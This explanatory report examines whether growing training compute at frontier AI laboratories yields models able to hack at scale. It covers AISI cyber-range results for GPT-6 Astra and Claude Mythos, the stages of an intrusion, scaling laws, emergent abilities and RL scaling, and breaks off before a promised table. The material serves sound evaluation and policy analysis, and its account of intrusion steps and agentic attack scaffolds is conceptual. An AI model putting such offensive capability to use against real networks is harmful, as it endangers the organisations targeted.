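# Compute scaling at frontier AI laboratories and the growth of offensive cyber capability

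## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They spend more on computing power, or compute, with each generation of models because more compute has so far produced better ones. Along with skill at mathematics and programming, the models have gained offensive cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems and to carry an intrusion through to its goal. 陈 (2026) reports in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its newest model, in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, later set it to attack the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, and it failed on every attempt. AISI's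 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved the same network in every run that it completed.

About two months separate the two releases. The cause of the difference is unclear, since OpenAI may have changed its training methods between the models as well as the amount of compute. AISI ran the models without their safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can do with a model), so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get out of them. OpenAI also rated Astra higher than GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber capability. It placed Sol at the High level of its scale. Before Astra's release, it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra, and it assigned Astra that level at the start of September.

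The question is whether growth in compute also produces models that can hack, and when such models might make large-scale hacking possible. Large-scale hacking means attacking many real targets without a matching number of skilled people. Experts looking at the same test results disagree a good deal about how soon that could happen.

### How a model is made, and where the compute goes

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Given some text, it uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are worthless. In pre-training, the laboratory feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and measures how badly it predicts each next token. This measure is called the loss. After each measurement, the training software shifts the parameters slightly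 in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The text includes source code, technical manuals and discussions of software faults, so a model learns a good deal about how computers work and fail even if nobody set out to teach it hacking.

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training performs about four more to correct the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

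Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To make the model better at completing tasks, laboratories add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. A large part of the compute for RL goes into these attempts, because a model may write many thousands of tokens before it is clear whether it has succeeded. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. A computer can also check hacking exercises. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, for instance, the model succeeds when it recovers a hidden string.

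After training, the model's parameters stay fixed. Running the trained model is called inference, and it takes compute of about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. For any job longer than a single answer, developers put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to propose the next command. The loop ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget, the most text it may read and write in one attempt. Attackers build scaffolds too. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cites a description by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect AI models to conventional security tools so that the models can plan steps, examine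 results and adapt the next attempt.

A hacking score depends on the token budget as well as the model and its scaffold. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred novels, and the model's performance was still rising at that limit. AISI later found that raising the limit changes both the ability a test measures and how fast the best models appear to improve.

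Inference also takes far less compute than training. On the rough figures above, one attempt of 100 million tokens by the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 300,000 of the compute used to pre-train it. The real ratio varies, since many current models use only some of their parameters for each token and long inputs take extra compute, but these effects are small next to the gap. Once a laboratory has trained a model, anyone with access can run many copies at once using only the compute for inference, whereas nobody can copy a skilled human intruder. This is the main reason to think that models could hack at a scale that people have not.

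### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation takes a series of steps, and a model may do well at some and badly at others. The attacker first looks for a way in, such as a forgotten machine reachable from the internet or an employee's stolen password. Getting further often means using a flaw in software. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids, and a zero-day is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it. The first computer an attacker controls seldom holds much of value, so the attacker moves through the network from machine to machine, gaining wider permissions along the way. The attacker has to avoid detection at least until reaching the goal, which may be to copy secret files, lock them for ransom or stop a service from running.

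Evaluators rebuild parts of this sequence in a cyber range, a simulated network in which they can test a multi-step attack. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, one AISI range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI has said that its earlier ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and that they have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. A model could therefore finish such a range without breaking into the network or avoiding detection. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* makes a similar point about the Astra test, in which the models also started inside the network.

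Scores for individual skills suggest that this omission matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private security company that evaluates frontier models, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Average success rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra in finding and exploiting software flaws, from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% in evasion, which means staying unnoticed. These are one company's tasks, and scores of 100% leave no room to measure further gains. Still, on this evidence the newer model was clearly better at exploiting flaws and attacking networks, but hardly better at evasion.

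### Four premises and a separate question of speed

The argument that leads from laboratories' spending to large-scale hacking has four premises:

1. More compute makes models more able in general.
2. The compute that laboratories use will keep growing.
3. General ability brings hacking ability with it.
4. Hacking ability shown in tests carries over to real targets, at scale.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each. The case that compute makes models better rests largely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss or another performance measure from compute, model size or data. But the argument needs models to do a job well, which is different from predicting text well. Whether compute keeps growing depends mostly on money, chips and electricity, so someone could be certain about the formulas and still doubt that investors will keep paying.

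General ability plausibly contributes to hacking ability, because much of hacking consists of reading code, guessing how a system behaves, testing the guess and trying again, and laboratories train models to do all of that for ordinary software work. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. Models improved at nearly everything else over the same period, which is consistent with the link but does not prove it. If laboratories also trained their models on security exercises, part of the gain came from that practice. The source of the gain matters because a laboratory could leave out the security exercises, but it could not remove the skills that hacking shares with ordinary programming without making a worse product.

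Extending test results to real targets involves separate claims about how difficult the targets are and how many are vulnerable. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the Astra result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also called it "perhaps likely" that the latest models, working without human help, could already compromise a portion of British companies' networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The two statements are compatible because many real networks are weaker than a hardened test network.

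The number of attacks may not depend on great skill. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC found a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, but that these attacks exploited weaknesses that were not new and the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary tools lacked. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Hacking could therefore spread widely among badly defended targets while the best-defended ones withstand it.

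A person can consistently accept everything up to the claim that general ability brings hacking ability, and reject the further claim that this ability carries over to real targets. The head of a well-staffed security team, for example, may grant that next year's models will have more compute behind them and will hack better in simulations. She can still object that success in a simulation without defenders is little evidence of success on a network where people investigate alarms, and that the public versions of the models have safeguards. Her opponent will answer that most organisations have no such team, and that safeguards do little to restrain an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

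One can just as consistently accept all four premises and expect slow change, because none of them includes a date. Compute can keep growing, but more slowly. Criminals need time to turn a capable model into a working operation, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

However, rejecting a premise does not show that we are safe. Even if compute stopped growing, better scaffolds or more practice on security tasks might still improve hacking, and existing models would remain.

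Evaluators measure speed using the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks and had lowered its estimate to under five months by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Small differences in doubling time compound. A one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in two years if it doubles every eight months, and to about 28 hours if it doubles every five.

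AISI, which measures these capabilities, has underestimated how fast they are growing. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as since saying that it sees no evidence of the acceleration slowing down. That statement describes the record so far and gives no reason why the trend must continue. One missed prediction is also weak evidence that the next will miss in the same direction.

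### Who supplies the evidence

Six organisations produce most of the measurements and assessments in this debate:

- AISI has tested frontier models for the British government since November 2023, often before their release, and had evaluated more than 30 by the end of 2025.
- The NCSC is the British government's technical authority on cyber security; it handles real incidents and publishes forecasts such as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028.
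- METR, an American non-profit organisation, developed the time horizon as a measure of general ability, chiefly on software tasks.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the compute, money and data centres behind frontier models, along with their benchmark scores.
- Irregular tests models' offensive skills, both one at a time and in longer attack scenarios.
- Lyptus Research applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks.

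## What scaling laws predict, and what they do not

The premise that more compute makes models more capable in general rests on measurements of how well models predict text. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, which means that each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. The number of layers and other details of a network's shape made little difference as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

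The exponents are small, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says these laws are influential because of the range over which they hold. A laboratory can train small, cheap models, fit a line to the results and estimate how well a very expensive model will perform before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

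### The Chinchilla formula

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size, with about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens for a tenfold increase in compute. Developers largely followed this advice. By 2022 the largest models of the standard type had more than 500 billion parameters, but most large models had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

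Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much data. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step. Engineers normally lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much data it was meant to see. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a shorter run with its own schedule, so their measurements understated what a model could learn from less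 data.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice at full scale. They trained a model named Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in ability. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. But the comparison covered only one pair of models, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had no tests at intermediate sizes.

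They summarised their training runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss per token. The loss on one token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, with the sign reversed.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because human writing is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
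- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers chose, along with E, to match the results of their runs.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. With a hundred times the compute, a laboratory could train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. The two terms would then shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, for a predicted loss of about 1.81.

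The total has fallen by only 6%, but the part above E, the only part training can remove, has halved. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, lowering the total by only about 0.06. The formula thus predicts that steady progress requires multiplying compute repeatedly, because adding the same amount each time brings smaller and smaller gains.

The published constants contain an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the original data points off a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It gives about 1.97 for the same example and 1.89 after the hundredfold increase, so the predicted gain drops from 0.12 to 0.09.

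The correction strengthened the practical advice, because it implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. Their published constants implied about 70. The correction is less reassuring about long-range prediction. The corrected value of E is 1.82, slightly above the loss of 1.81 that the original constants predict after a hundredfold increase in compute, so on the corrected fit no amount of compute would reach that loss. The difference is within the margin of error for E, but two fits to much the same data can give nearly the same losses for existing models and still differ on how much further loss can fall.

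Work published in 2026 has proposed further changes to the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula has no theoretical basis and fits worse than standard machine-learning methods, and proposes replacing it with a neural network that predicts the loss. But when only model size or only data varied in the paper's experiments, power laws fitted the results with about a tenth or less of the error of exponential curves. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas, which cut the error on the most distant predictions by more than four-fifths in one test but only slightly in another. Both papers concern which curve best fits the data, and neither suggests that loss stops falling as compute grows.

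Other revisions deal with the supply of text. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once, which becomes harder to achieve as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to text that the laboratory repeats, rewords or generates, and counts each such token as a fraction of a fresh one. On this account, a laboratory with a fixed stock of text cannot reduce its model's loss below a certain level, however much compute it spends reworking that text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that a laboratory short of text should spend extra compute on a larger model rather than on more passes over the same data, which reverses earlier advice.

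The best division of compute also depends on the laboratory's goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb for getting the most out of a training budget. A company that expects millions of users also has to pay for inference, and it may save money overall by training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have quite different running costs, which matters to anyone who wants to run many copies at once.

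### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average per token, so the effect of a small difference compounds over a passage. On a typical passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 1.81 assigns the actual text a probability roughly 200,000 times as high as a model with a loss of 1.94 does.

The average can also hide large changes on rare tokens. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, and many others can only be guessed. Suppose, as an invented example, that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and that a weaker model gives the correct result a probability of 1% while a better model gives it 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but this lowers the average over the thousand tokens by only 0.0045. A fall of 0.12 in the average could therefore include many improvements of this kind.

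For the same reason, the loss does not show which skills have improved. Hoffmann and colleagues compared how well Gopher and Chinchilla predicted different kinds of text and found uneven gains. Chinchilla's error was about 11% lower than Gopher's on program code from GitHub but only about 3% lower on a collection of mathematics problems, a difference nobody could have worked out from the average loss. On the MMLU exams, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so some of the test material may have been in its training data.

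Some evidence suggests that the laws apply beyond ordinary prose. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model improved on text like its training data, it improved by a similar amount on books and Wikipedia. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on GitHub code alone and again found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Models trained with more compute therefore probably get better at predicting code, which is relevant to hacking. Finding out whether they can use this knowledge to complete a long task requires testing them on such tasks.

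### The dispute over sudden abilities

Early evidence suggested that skills might not improve as smoothly as loss, so evaluators might not be able to watch a dangerous skill approach over several generations of models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM, trained with about five times as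 much compute, did.

The threshold for arithmetic differed by a factor of five between two families of models, so it does not depend on the task alone, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. Better data or training could bring out an ability with less compute. But their examples raised the worry that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grew. Ganguli and colleagues argued this in 2022, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

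Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the abruptness can come from the scoring rule. Tests of arithmetic often require an exact match. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, explains that such a rule treats an answer with one wrong digit as just as bad as one with a billion wrong digits. A model can therefore get closer to the right answer while its score stays at zero. Schaeffer et al. found that many of the jumps became smooth curves when they used scores that give credit for near misses. They also produced an apparent jump in an image model, where nobody had claimed to see one, by applying a harsh scoring rule.

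Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were close to chance. However, they considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to produce a long answer exactly.

The effect of all-or-nothing scoring is easy to calculate for a hacking exercise such as AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones". Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the 32nd power.

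| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.97 | 20.1 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

An evaluator who recorded only completed attempts would see almost no successes until the chance of success per step reached 0.90, and then a sharp rise, although the chance per step had risen by less than a tenth. Counting completed steps would have shown progress much earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on AISI's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra's success two months later could reflect a modest gain in reliability across many steps, but the two results alone are not enough to show this.

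Real steps are unlikely to be independent. One very hard step can block a model that can easily complete the other 31, and the final score then depends almost entirely on that step. A model may also correct its own mistakes, which makes it more likely to finish than the table suggests. Even so, long tasks should remain much more sensitive than short ones to small changes in reliability. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is only partly reassuring, because an intruder does little harm to a network's owner by completing nine of the 32 steps but a great deal by completing them all. A jump in the all-or-nothing score is therefore a real jump in harm, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

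Later research has found abrupt changes that the scoring rule does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports how models scored at many points during training on two benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. Scores stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then they began to rise. The same turning point appeared when the researchers used a gradual measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. This result ties ability to loss more closely than the earlier examples did, but it helps less with forecasting, because researchers learn where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it.

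Chance also affects what a model learns and when. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models that differed only in their random starting values and tested them on sums longer than those in their training data. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the point in training at which an ability appears is also random. It describes one way to reconcile such jumps with the scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, their sum can still be a smooth curve.

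A model may also have an ability before it appears in tests. In the same experiments, altering a few of the network's internal components brought out an ability before the model would have shown it unaided. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, who found that a little further training can bring out abilities that smaller models have but cannot normally use. A model's failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, particularly if outsiders can retrain the model.

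*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers do not yet know which reflect a real change inside the model. Much of the evidence for real changes comes from small models or exam questions, so it is uncertain how far it applies to an agent breaking into a network. Evaluators can make surprises less likely by scoring partial progress, but they cannot rule them out.

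### Reinforcement learning

The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe pre-training, not reinforcement learning (RL), which has taken a growing share of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), but this was only 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute.

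Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law of RL. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a computer can check. They set aside 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R = S + (T − S)/(1 + (M/C)^k)

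Here R is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, S is the starting rate, and T is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. With k = 2, close to the value they found for their own method in one comparison, the model reaches 50% of its possible gain at M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Beyond that point, more compute of the same kind raises the success rate very little.

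In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the model's results up to 100,000. They also found that training methods differ both in how quickly the model improves and in the ceiling it approaches. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts.

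The ceiling applies to one model, one training method and one set of problems, and a laboratory can change all three. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with one-sixth of the RL compute. Pre-training compute can therefore make later RL more productive, and a curve that levels off in one experiment is weak evidence that RL in general will soon stop producing gains.

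There is more reason to doubt that the curve applies to hacking. Khatri and colleagues drew their test problems from the same collection as the training problems, and did not fully examine how well the gains transfer to other kinds of problem. They worked mostly on mathematics, with some code. An intrusion requires a model to act over many turns, and they left tasks of that kind to future work.

Research published in October 2026 casts some doubt on long-range prediction even within the tested subjects. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly, since most training runs stop long before the curve would level off. But they give different predictions for larger amounts of compute, which are the predictions investors and safety evaluators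 need. Predictions were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. This range is short compared with the tenfold growth in RL budgets between models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for a given RL budget follows a power law, as in pre-training, but notes that few earlier studies exist. Scaling laws for RL are still much less well established than those for pre-training.

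### Compute at the time of use

A laboratory or user can also improve a model's results without further training, by using more inference compute on a task. The simplest way is to have the model try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. This works only when someone or something can recognise the success, as in a CTF exercise.

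*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents working on long tasks with a baseline of repeated independent attempts. It expresses performance as an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one of two equally capable competitors makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to produce the best attempt. Each tenfold increase in compute spent this way therefore adds exactly 400 points. An agent that gains more than this by working longer is using the extra compute better than repeated attempts would, for example by learning from its mistakes. An agent that gains less would do better to start afresh several times.

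Extra attempts within a task can raise a model's success rate as much as improving the model can. In the 32-step example, a model with a 0.90 chance of completing each step finishes about 3% of the time. If the same model can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, its chance per step rises to 0.99 and it finishes about 72% of the time. The retries add only about a tenth to the number of steps it attempts. AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens suggests that extra inference compute helps with long hacking tasks to some degree.

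The calculation assumes that the model can tell when a step has failed, that a second try is independent of the first, and that the failure does no lasting damage. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge may fail every time for the same reason. On a defended network, a failed step may also set off an alarm that ends the attempt.

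## Why laboratories keep buying more compute, and what could stop them

A laboratory can use scaling laws to estimate how far the loss will fall if it buys more compute, but not to determine whether the purchase is worth the money or whether it should build the model at all. The laboratories have published several reasons for going ahead. They also use those reasons to raise money, so the objections deserve as much attention.

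### The laboratories' reasons

The oldest argument for buying more compute is that scale has worked before. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computation keep beating methods built on human expertise. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, until programs that used search or learning on faster computers overtook them. But Sutton's lesson covers a broad class of methods, and it can't be used to predict which of them will keep improving. He has since argued that language models may be a dead end, because they learn by imitating human text instead of from their own experience.

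Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues from the record of language models alone. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes "a smooth, unyielding increase" in their cognitive abilities, regardless of the public mood. In an interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he says progress has matched his expectations to within a year or two, although he would not have predicted the direction it took in coding. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, objects that people are now reinterpreting scaling laws so that they still seem to hold, as they did with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His objection has merit, because the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas cover only pre-training, while the increase Amodei describes also reflects RL, longer work on each task and better methods. That increase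 is good evidence that the laboratories' spending as a whole has improved their models, but weaker evidence of what ten times as many chips would achieve on their own.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

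The logarithmic relationship between resources and intelligence is, taken alone, a reason not to spend more. If each step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before, a step that costs $1 billion is followed by one that costs $10 billion and another that costs $100 billion. A laboratory gains from paying for these steps only if their value rises at least as fast as their cost, and scaling laws don't measure value. Falling prices widen the market, but they also let customers buy last year's ability for a tenth of the price, so a laboratory that has just paid for the largest model has to earn back the cost quickly.

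Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) justifies building frontier models on safety grounds, arguing that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability and that some safety techniques work only on large models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that slowing down to study the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

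But if that is right, a laboratory can do a lot of safety research without training anything more capable. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also concedes that a company that is ahead speeds up the whole field. He argues, though, that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead also pushes its competitors to race for capability. He adds that Amodei admits a company can improve others' safety practices without being in first place.

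Competition is another reason laboratories keep buying compute. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that stopping is unrealistic, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Any laboratory can reason the same way about any other, and if they all act on it, they create the race they cite as their reason for continuing. The argument depends on how close the rivals are. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. Rivals need compute too, so the restrictions on chip exports to China that Amodei supports would give American laboratories more room to slow down.

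Growing revenue also gives laboratories a reason to buy more compute. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, while its compute spending as a share of revenue fell from 201% to 55%, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company says its customers want more computing capacity than it has. If so, new chips can bring in revenue as soon as they arrive. But Anthropic ordered the capacity behind this year's revenue 12 to 18 months in advance, before demand surged. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) cites the company's warning that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

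Finally, the laboratories argue that defenders should have strong models first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. OpenAI gives approved defenders access to more of its models' cyber abilities through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

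The head start helps only to the extent that defenders can fix flaws before attackers obtain a similar model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, which Amodei says probably gave up a good part of its lead of several months over competitors. Four months is enough for a large software company to fix many flaws, but it is less useful to a hospital or a town council that rarely updates its machines. Restrictions on everyone else can also slow or stop legitimate defensive work, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. The head start is a reason to release a model carefully once it exists. It justifies building the model only if somebody else would soon have built a similar one, so it depends on the argument about rivals.

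### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the hundredfold increase needed to halve the removable part of the loss takes just under three years.

AI computing clusters have grown more slowly than training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) covers 500 clusters built since 2019. The performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, and their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest at the time, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If these trends continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

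The clusters double every nine months, which means they grow about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for training compute. Laboratories can make up the difference by training for longer, using a larger share of their chips for one run or calculating with less precise numbers, but they can't keep doing any of these indefinitely. Unless the clusters begin to grow faster, the growth of training runs should eventually slow towards the clusters' rate.

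Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers or run ordinary cloud services, so the total is a poor guide to the size of training runs.

Tom's Hardware calculated the following figures, in billions of dollars, from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. The research and training figures are minimum estimates and include the company's own use of its models.

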